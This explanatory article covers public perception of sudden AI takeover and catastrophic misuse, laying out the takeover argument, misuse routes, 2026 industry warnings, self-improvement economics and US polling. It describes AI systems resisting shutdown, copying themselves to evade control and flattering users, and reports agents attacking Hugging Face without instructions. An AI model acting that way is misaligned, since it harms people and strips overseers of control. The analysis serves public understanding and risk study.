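# Public perception of sudden AI takeover and catastrophic misuse scenarios

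## What the scenarios claim and who makes the claims

The public debate about sudden AI catastrophe concerns two kinds of event. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over people, against their wishes. In catastrophic misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause very large harm, for example through mass cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some AI researchers, company leaders and campaigners warn that either could happen within years. Others with similar credentials call the warnings speculative, or a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Pollsters and social scientists have tried to measure how the general public views the dispute, mostly in the United States.

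Sudden AI takeover and catastrophic misuse both come up in discussions of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A misuse catastrophe could kill millions of people without being existential in this sense. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that both critics and proponents of the warnings use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The paper reserves "existential" for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia. A person who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity could have any of these outcomes in mind.

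### Takeover in steps

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for a takeover step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so an AI system may end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Whatever its final goal, certain intermediate aims will help it reach that goal, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. It usually appears alongside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make a system kinder.

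Next in the scenario, AI progress speeds up. An AI system that is good at AI research helps build a better system, which is then better at the research. This is called recursive self-improvement, and if it becomes strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human effort, the result is an intelligence explosion. At some point people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goals. The system resists because it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. By then it plans and persuades far better than its makers, and they fail to stop it.

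Nothing in the chain requires malice. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people to stop them from turning it off. An intelligence explosion and a takeover are separate claims, although popular accounts tend to combine them. AI systems could improve rapidly and remain obedient. Conversely, some writers think that a system with extreme but narrow abilities would be dangerous enough even if it didn't match people in every area.

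### Misuse, and the way from a flaw to damage

Misuse scenarios require much less of the technology than takeover scenarios do. A person supplies the intention, so the system needs no goals of its own and no ability to improve itself. Swoboda and colleagues write that AI could make such a person more dangerous by helping to design deadlier weapons and by giving untrained people access to expert knowledge. Their example of weapon design is an experiment that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. The experimenters took an AI system built to design medicines, set it to look for toxic molecules instead, and obtained thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. To turn a candidate molecule into a weapon, somebody would still have to make the substance, store it and spread it, and the experiment did not test whether AI helps an amateur with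 any of those steps.

Software is the other route to mass harm. In the misuse scenario, a criminal gang or a government uses an AI system to search for ways into hospitals, banks or power grids. In the takeover scenario, the system searches for its own ends, perhaps at first only to get out of its makers' computers. Automated discovery of software flaws therefore worries people who fear either outcome. People discussing these scenarios often skip over how much has to happen between finding a flaw and hurting anybody.

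A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an attacker do something the software's makers did not intend. For example, if a program reads a file without checking its length, a file that is too long may spill into parts of the computer's memory meant for other data. Someone who notices this has found a vulnerability but does not yet have a way to exploit it.

An exploit is a working method of attacking through the vulnerability. Most overlong files would only crash the program, so the attacker has to craft one that makes the program run the attacker's commands. The attacker also has to get past the computer's other protections. Many flaws never lead to a usable exploit.

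Causing damage requires even more. The attacker needs a target that still runs the faulty version, a way to reach it, and a path from that machine to something whose failure hurts people. The defenders must also fail to notice in time or be unable to restore what they lose. But they can use the same tools to find and repair flaws, so much depends on whether repairs spread faster than attacks. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, could in principle go from finding a flaw to causing damage without an expert at each stage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made news in 2026 for finding a great many flaws, but that does not establish how many of them an attacker could use or what harm would follow.

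### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Campaigners usually describe both scenarios as sudden. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh introduced the standard terms for sudden and gradual risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller, individually survivable disruptions that weaken a society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

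The two kinds of catastrophe differ in cause as well as pace. A decisive catastrophe starts from a single superintelligent system that can act everywhere at once. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems do local harm, and the harms make one another worse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, when faked media have ruined public discussion, automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and states too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate drift into war.

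The last blow in this gradual story is therefore sudden, and it is the kind that people who worry about misuse have in mind. Her classification puts cyberattacks and other malicious uses among the "social" risks of AI, which writers usually contrast with existential ones, whereas Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as one of two main pathways to extinction. The distinction between sudden and gradual is more useful for sorting arguments than for sorting survey answers, since someone who expects AI to "end badly" may never have considered how fast.

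Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, show a society sliding towards ruin with hardly any opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. Even mistaken beliefs can have effects, as when a rumour of bankruptcy leads depositors to withdraw their money and a sound bank fails. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists. He supports this with historical analogies but no measurements. If he is even partly right, people's beliefs about a takeover matter whether or not one is coming.

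### How the claims reached the public

The fear that machines will take over is older than the computer industry. The novelist Samuel Butler alluded to rule by machines in 1863, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing telling his audience in 1951 to "expect the machines to take control" at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

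Good was hopeful about this, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good tend to omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to control it. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his forecast, which proved wrong, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

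For decades the idea stayed within a small circle of specialists and enthusiasts. After 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky developed much of the modern argument, writing mainly on blogs and in other informal places, and Bostrom gave it academic form. The publicity text for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reproduced on a University of York web page, compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any earlier work on the subject.

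The argument reached the wider public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit where Uuk also works, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter raised fears of propaganda, job losses, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Kahn (2023) reported it on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the names in that headline partly explain why the letter drew wide attention. By August 2026 it had 31,810 signatures, and a 2025 statement from the same institute had more than 134,000. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe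 and the public strongly supports it.

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short because they thought experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns and wanted to make it easier.

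The sentence does not specify how AI would kill anybody, but the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described possible pathways in an email to journalists. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, lists AI-designed bioweapons among them. Misuse was therefore part of the warning from the start, though few people who saw the headlines could have known it. Hendrycks also told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) supported the warning with a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future.

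Governments took up the subject in 2023, and that November Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good and Alan Turing had worked.

In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay in January that, according to Semafor, warned of AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making bioweapons. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he found the "doomerism" of campaigners in 2023 exaggerated and almost religious in its language, but thought the danger was considerably closer in 2026 than it had been then.

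By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, because recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without instructions to do so (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This does not fit neatly as either sudden takeover or catastrophic misuse, since no person orders the attack and it stops short of rule over humanity. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though Amodei still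 considered a halt infeasible and undesirable.

Readers have reason to take these statements seriously because developers see their own systems before anyone else does. But readers also have reason to be wary, because developers sell those systems, and Amodei supports the claim that AI now speeds up AI research by citing what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about themselves.

### The public, the commentators and the evidence

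"The public" below means people with no professional part in the dispute who answer polls, take part in experiments and focus groups, or post about AI as ordinary users. "Commentators" are people who address an audience about the warnings, such as journalists, editors, bloggers and academics writing for general readers. They disagree with one another. The editors of *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk in 2023. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered them in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. The mathematician Olle Häggström also disagrees with *Nature*, and criticises the developers for doing too little. When Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic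 is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. Some people belong to more than one group, such as a researcher who signs an open letter and then writes a newspaper column about it.

Judging their plausibility requires argument and technical evidence. Public opinion cannot settle the question, because a majority can overestimate or underestimate how plausible the scenarios are.

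A poll can show how many people in a population choose a given answer to a given question in a given month. A small change in wording may change the result, and respondents often answer questions they had never thought about before. Fear of AI also differs from salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Someone may call extinction by AI a real possibility and still vote based on food prices. Polls that repeat the same question show how answers change over time, but not what caused the change.

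Researchers study causes with survey experiments, which randomly assign participants to see different messages so that differences in their answers can be attributed to the messages. These experiments can test framing, meaning which aspect of a subject a message stresses. However, participants usually answer minutes after reading, and in daily life they don't have to read a message to the end. A focus group of a dozen people talking for an hour can show how they reason and where they got an idea, but not how common the idea is.

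Studies of news and social media measure attention by tracking what outlets print and what users share. This may not reflect what the public believes, since people share things they disbelieve and most people post little. Case studies of single events, including two good ones from 2026, record reactions as they unfold, but each event has peculiarities that no later one will repeat. Only data from other countries can show whether American results hold elsewhere.

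## Arguments over whether it could happen soon

A sudden AI takeover could happen soon only if five conditions are met. AI must speed up AI research, and the resulting improvements must speed it up further, a process called an intelligence explosion. The system this produces must be able to gain power and must act to gain it, and people must fail to stop it. Catastrophic misuse doesn't require all of these conditions, so doubts about an intelligence explosion do little to rule it out.

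Economists have put rough numbers on the first two steps. For the other three there are mostly arguments, surveys of experts and a few incidents.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the best-known case that the first step is well under way. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) measures tasks by how long they would take a person. The best AI systems could do tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022 and 40 minutes in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in 2026. Much of AI researchers' work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, so on this reasoning AI could already do a large part of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

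Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that a system able to design and develop its successor on its own is "not there yet" and is not inevitable.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collect what AI developers have published about themselves. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared research decisions by its staff and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, against 50% for the 2025 models.

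Neither figure measures progress, because an engineer can add eight times as much code without producing a better model eight times as fast, and people judge their own productivity badly. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. The models' skills are also uneven. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems.

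Writing code is only part of AI research. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and a researcher who codes faster still has to wait for those to finish. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Most people in the debate now accept that AI helps with AI research but disagree about how much. Nearly all the data come from companies that sell the systems.

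### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. It doesn't follow automatically, and a simple equation shows why. Let A stand for the level of AI capability, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^φ

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, k is a constant that sets the general pace, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing capability affects further progress. More capable AI does more of the research, which raises φ. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, which lowers φ because the remaining ones are harder.

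If φ is below 1, capability keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year, so growth is slower than exponential. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Above 1 every doubling comes faster than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| φ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
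|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3 years 4 months |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable on whatever scale A uses. With φ at 1.5, the equation reaches infinity about a month after the tenth doubling, which no real process can do. The twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours, during which somebody or something would have to devise, train and test a new model. Toby Ord points out that growth of this kind requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model the delay before an improvement yields benefits, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty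 of further gains. A realistic version of the fear is therefore a burst in which years of progress arrive within months, which could be enough to overwhelm the people in charge.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ was also below 1 in past software and AI research when economists left out the help that AI itself gives. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automates AI research, the extra feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes how Tom Davidson thinks this could happen. Perhaps a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, he suggests, and a company with an equally good AI system could run thousands or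 millions of copies.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough now. Their test is whether progress would go on accelerating if the developers hired nobody and bought no more chips. They split the loop into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research, meaning how fast AI methods become more efficient compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about 1.
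- The second is how much capability rises as methods become more efficient. The economists put it at about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.
- The third is how much research effort each extra point on that index adds. Nobody has measured this directly.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to add at least 15% to research effort, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff have become four times as productive since then, each point has added only about 9%. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

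However, the 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on the estimate that methods become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates that range from 1.5 times to ten times. With everything else unchanged, the tenfold estimate gives a threshold of about 7%, which would mean the loop is already strong enough, and the lowest estimate gives a threshold above 40%. The result suggests that the loop is probably not strong enough yet, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty. The economists also expect the effect of each extra point to be growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

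The same note points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some count any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve the term for a process that runs without people. Dario Amodei could therefore write in September 2026 that it was "starting to happen" without contradicting his own company's earlier statement that it was not there yet.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them practically free. The total cost falls by about half and stays there until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also list possible shortages of data, computing power for experiments, and money. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more AI agents to a problem will bring more repetition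 and waste, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi found no recorded case of sustained self-improvement, of AI with strategic awareness, or of lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. He reported that self-improvement experiments produced small gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people created every major new design from 2023 to 2025.

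The two graphs behind this argument are weak evidence. One plots a smooth line of "observed" progress, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a known statistical law, so it would have looked smooth regardless of actual progress. The other shows yearly gains on a standard test falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Todd reports that Epoch sees a faster trend from early 2024 on its broader index.

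El Louadi's main claim about self-improvement nevertheless held up in 2026, since neither Anthropic nor the economists say that a self-sustaining acceleration has started. His claim that people control every relevant stage of development is harder to defend now that developers hand so much of the work to AI. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion, which he cites as a reason to doubt that one is near, are weak evidence. In most versions of the argument, an explosion comes only after AI can do nearly all of the research, and until recently AI could do almost none of it.

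### From research skill to power

If the feedback does compound, it would produce a system that is extremely good at AI research, but that system would still have to become powerful outside the laboratory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is most concerned about "powerful AI", which he defines partly as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. Swoboda and colleagues write that a superintelligence could use such abilities to make money on the financial markets, sway public opinion with persuasive messages and faked identities, and break into government and military networks.

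A superintelligence would have these abilities by definition, because the term means a system that far outperforms people in virtually every domain. But an intelligence explosion might not produce a system with all of them. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely at first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, games and mathematics. A system could improve very quickly at these and remain mediocre at running a business or judging a political situation. Some sceptics argue that neither humans nor machines can learn to solve real-world problems without slow and costly practice in the world. The wider effects of AI have been modest so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

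That is good evidence against rapid economic upheaval but weaker evidence against a takeover. Breaking into computers is more like mathematics than management, because an attempt either works or doesn't, and the system can check the result immediately. A narrow acceleration might therefore provide the first skill a takeover would need, although finding security flaws is still a long way from carrying out mass attacks.

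Another objection, made by Blake Richards and others in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, is that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. This is a better argument against extinction than against takeover, since rulers have often depended on the labour of the people they ruled.

### Whether it would want to

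The case for the fourth step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Experts disagree about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Of these, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, but 37% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own. Field found that answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

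Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though they were in effect judging that argument. The least worried tended to know least about research on AI safety. Field concludes that better explanation of the basic concepts would help. It might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field worked.

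Those who doubt the fourth step commonly argue that AI has no reason to want survival or dominance, because engineers design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Among several well-documented faults of current models, El Louadi finds flattery particularly revealing. The models tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. This looks like too much deference rather than a desire for power, but the makers didn't intend it and have struggled to remove it. Flattery therefore supports the first premise of the takeover argument, that people find it hard to specify what they want, but not the last, that the system will seek control.

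The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for. Calling it a first attempt at taking power would require evidence that the agents had goals beyond their immediate task.

### Whether people would stop it

Many critics accept the earlier steps for the sake of argument and reply that people will have plenty of chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, who then headed Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

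They have little faith in the later ones. They argue that a superintelligence would foresee an attempt to switch it off, and could copy itself to other machines or make itself so central to power grids and banks that a shutdown would do great damage. This argument is convincing if the system really is superior in every way, but then the conclusion follows mostly from the definition of superintelligence. The argument is much weaker for a system that excels at programming and is ordinary at everything else, because such a system might hide well and still make mistakes that people notice.

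Only 35% of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3.

Swoboda and colleagues think that stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but they see two obstacles. Developers may not recognise a dangerous system in time, because new abilities have appeared without warning before and nobody fully understands how the models work. Competition also discourages developers from stopping alone. As evidence, they cite the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, which no laboratory joined. That evidence looks somewhat dated now that Amodei has called for a slower pace, in 2026, and Sam Altman has agreed, although agreeing to slow down falls far short of stopping.

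The public and governments could act as defenders alongside laboratories. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out public resistance, and the same objection applies to the sudden one. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also take the Trump administration's response to Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that even a government that had favoured a hands-off approach may step in. Such resistance could slow the feedback long before anybody needs to shut an AI down if progress depends on building ever more data centres, but it would help much less if better software alone were enough.

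Other critics say that AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness and malice, and that society should work on those instead of studying takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that some dangers don't come from a failing in any useful sense. Researchers working separately might each act responsibly and still together produce something dangerous. If critics count that as a failing too, their claim becomes true of every technology and uninformative about AI in particular. They add that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one camp must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to trust people to manage the risk well.

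### Multiplying the steps

Since a takeover needs all five steps, some people estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For illustration, if each step has a probability of 50%, the probability of all five is about 3%. If each has a probability of 80%, the result is about 33%. Someone can therefore think every step is more likely than not and still think a takeover is unlikely, and modest differences at each step can change the result tenfold.

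Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget this and judge the steps one at a time, although the steps are correlated. A world in which AI research automates easily is probably also one in which AI is good at many other things. For example, there could be two equally likely cases. In the first, AI is easy to improve and hard to control, and each of five steps has a probability of 0.9. In the second, each step has a probability of 0.1. Each step's average probability is 0.5, but the chance that all five happen is about 30%, not the 3% found by multiplying the averages.

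There may also be several routes to the same outcome. A system might gain power without an intelligence explosion, which would remove one of the five steps and double the probability from 3% to 6%. Three unrelated routes with a 3% chance each would give a combined chance of about 9%.

Sceptics can also manipulate the result by changing the number of steps. Dividing the same story into ten steps at 0.8 each lowers the result from 33% to 11%, although nothing about the world has changed. Multiplying probabilities is useful for finding which step two people disagree about, but it is a poor way to get a reliable overall probability. Even a low result would not settle whether to worry about a disaster of this size.

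### What forecasters expect

Forecast dates also vary widely. Field cites a large AI Impacts survey of researchers who publish at a leading machine learning conference. The median respondent expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Field warns that such results quickly become outdated, because the release of ChatGPT alone shifted researchers' views considerably. Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is more than thirty years earlier than the survey's median.

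However, the two forecasts concern different events. An AI system could train its own successor while people still outperformed it in many other kinds of work. Training a successor without human help also would not prove that progress was accelerating, because the successor might be only slightly better and the next one might take just as long to train.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events. Both groups thought a large acceleration was unlikely but plausible, and they answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

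The best-known individual estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover nearly the whole range. According to Field, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

### Why the two sides disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested whether people this far apart have different values or whether one side doesn't know the facts. It used transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme on which many AI researchers and company leaders have appeared. Three language models were used to break each guest's argument into its premises and to compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the study found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and in 82% of the pairings the two conclusions could not both be true.

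They then looked for root disagreements, which don't follow from other disagreements. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Current facts made up a larger share of all the premises, at nearly 39%. Pessimists tended to see advanced AI as something that emerges and outgrows its makers' understanding, while optimists saw it as something engineers design and correct as they go.

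The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues also point to an earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months. That project reached much the same diagnosis and barely brought the two sides closer.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to keep pace, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously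 complex software to run for a century or more without a single error. Measurements of AI progress should gradually help answer the first question. The second is harder to answer because only a serious failure would test it conclusively.

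## Polls: how many people are afraid, and of what

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, pollsters asked Americans in three national polls whether AI might wipe out humanity. The headline figures, in date order, were 63%, 73% and 33%. Each poll used a different question, so the figures don't show that fear rose for two weeks and then fell by more than half.

The London firm Public First ran the earliest of the three polls, for *Politico*. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and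 the polling company Ipsos asked about several possible risks of AI, and 33% of respondents rated human extinction a high risk, according to ABC's account in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | What it asked | Dates and sample (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, reported by The Express Tribune | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults, online | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
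| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Published 30 September; US adults | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH | How high the risk of human extinction is "due to the growth of AI" | 9–13 October; 2,545 US adults, with some questions put to half of them | 33% high risk |

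Sampling error cannot explain the differences. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for the Politico poll and 2 for the ABC poll, or 2.8 for questions that ABC asked only half its sample.

Much of the gap comes from how many answers each headline includes. If only the strongest answers count, 38% were very concerned, 37% saw an almost certain or significant risk, and 33% saw a high risk. The close match is partly luck, since "very concerned" and "high risk" need not mean the same thing, but it suggests that roughly a third of Americans take the idea very seriously. Another quarter to a third choose a middle answer such as "somewhat concerned" or "moderate", and including them turns a minority into a large majority. Politico included them in its summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes.

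### Risk, likelihood and concern

None of the three polls specified what probability each answer stood for. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably answer the Politico question differently, because 5% is a small chance of rain but a very high chance of a plane crash. The strongest answer is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that about one in six American adults is almost certain AI will destroy humanity. Some of them probably are, but others may have chosen it to show how much they dislike or distrust AI.

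The questions did not set a date either, although the warnings are mostly about the next few years. Answers can depend heavily on the time frame. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within various periods. In that poll, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. The autumn polls of 2026 therefore cannot show how many Americans expect a sudden catastrophe soon.

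Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, because a person can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking that it almost certainly won't. Calling extinction likely requires a stronger belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% called extinction by AI likely.

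A common objection to asking people how concerned they are is that their answers mix likelihood with severity. Someone may be very concerned about a 1% chance of AI catastrophe because everyone would die. Someone else may think AI will probably wipe out humanity in a few centuries and not worry about it. Both answers make sense, but a pollster who sees only the level of concern would conclude that the first person thinks the catastrophe is more likely.

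In April 2023, YouGov asked people how likely each of nine possible causes was to end the human race, and how concerned they were that it would. For AI, 44% thought this at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. The gap was much wider for an act of God, at 62% for likelihood and 42% for concern. AI ranked fifth by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, but seventh by likelihood. The similar totals for AI do not prove that the same people gave both answers, or that the two questions measure the same thing.

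### What changes the answers and what does not

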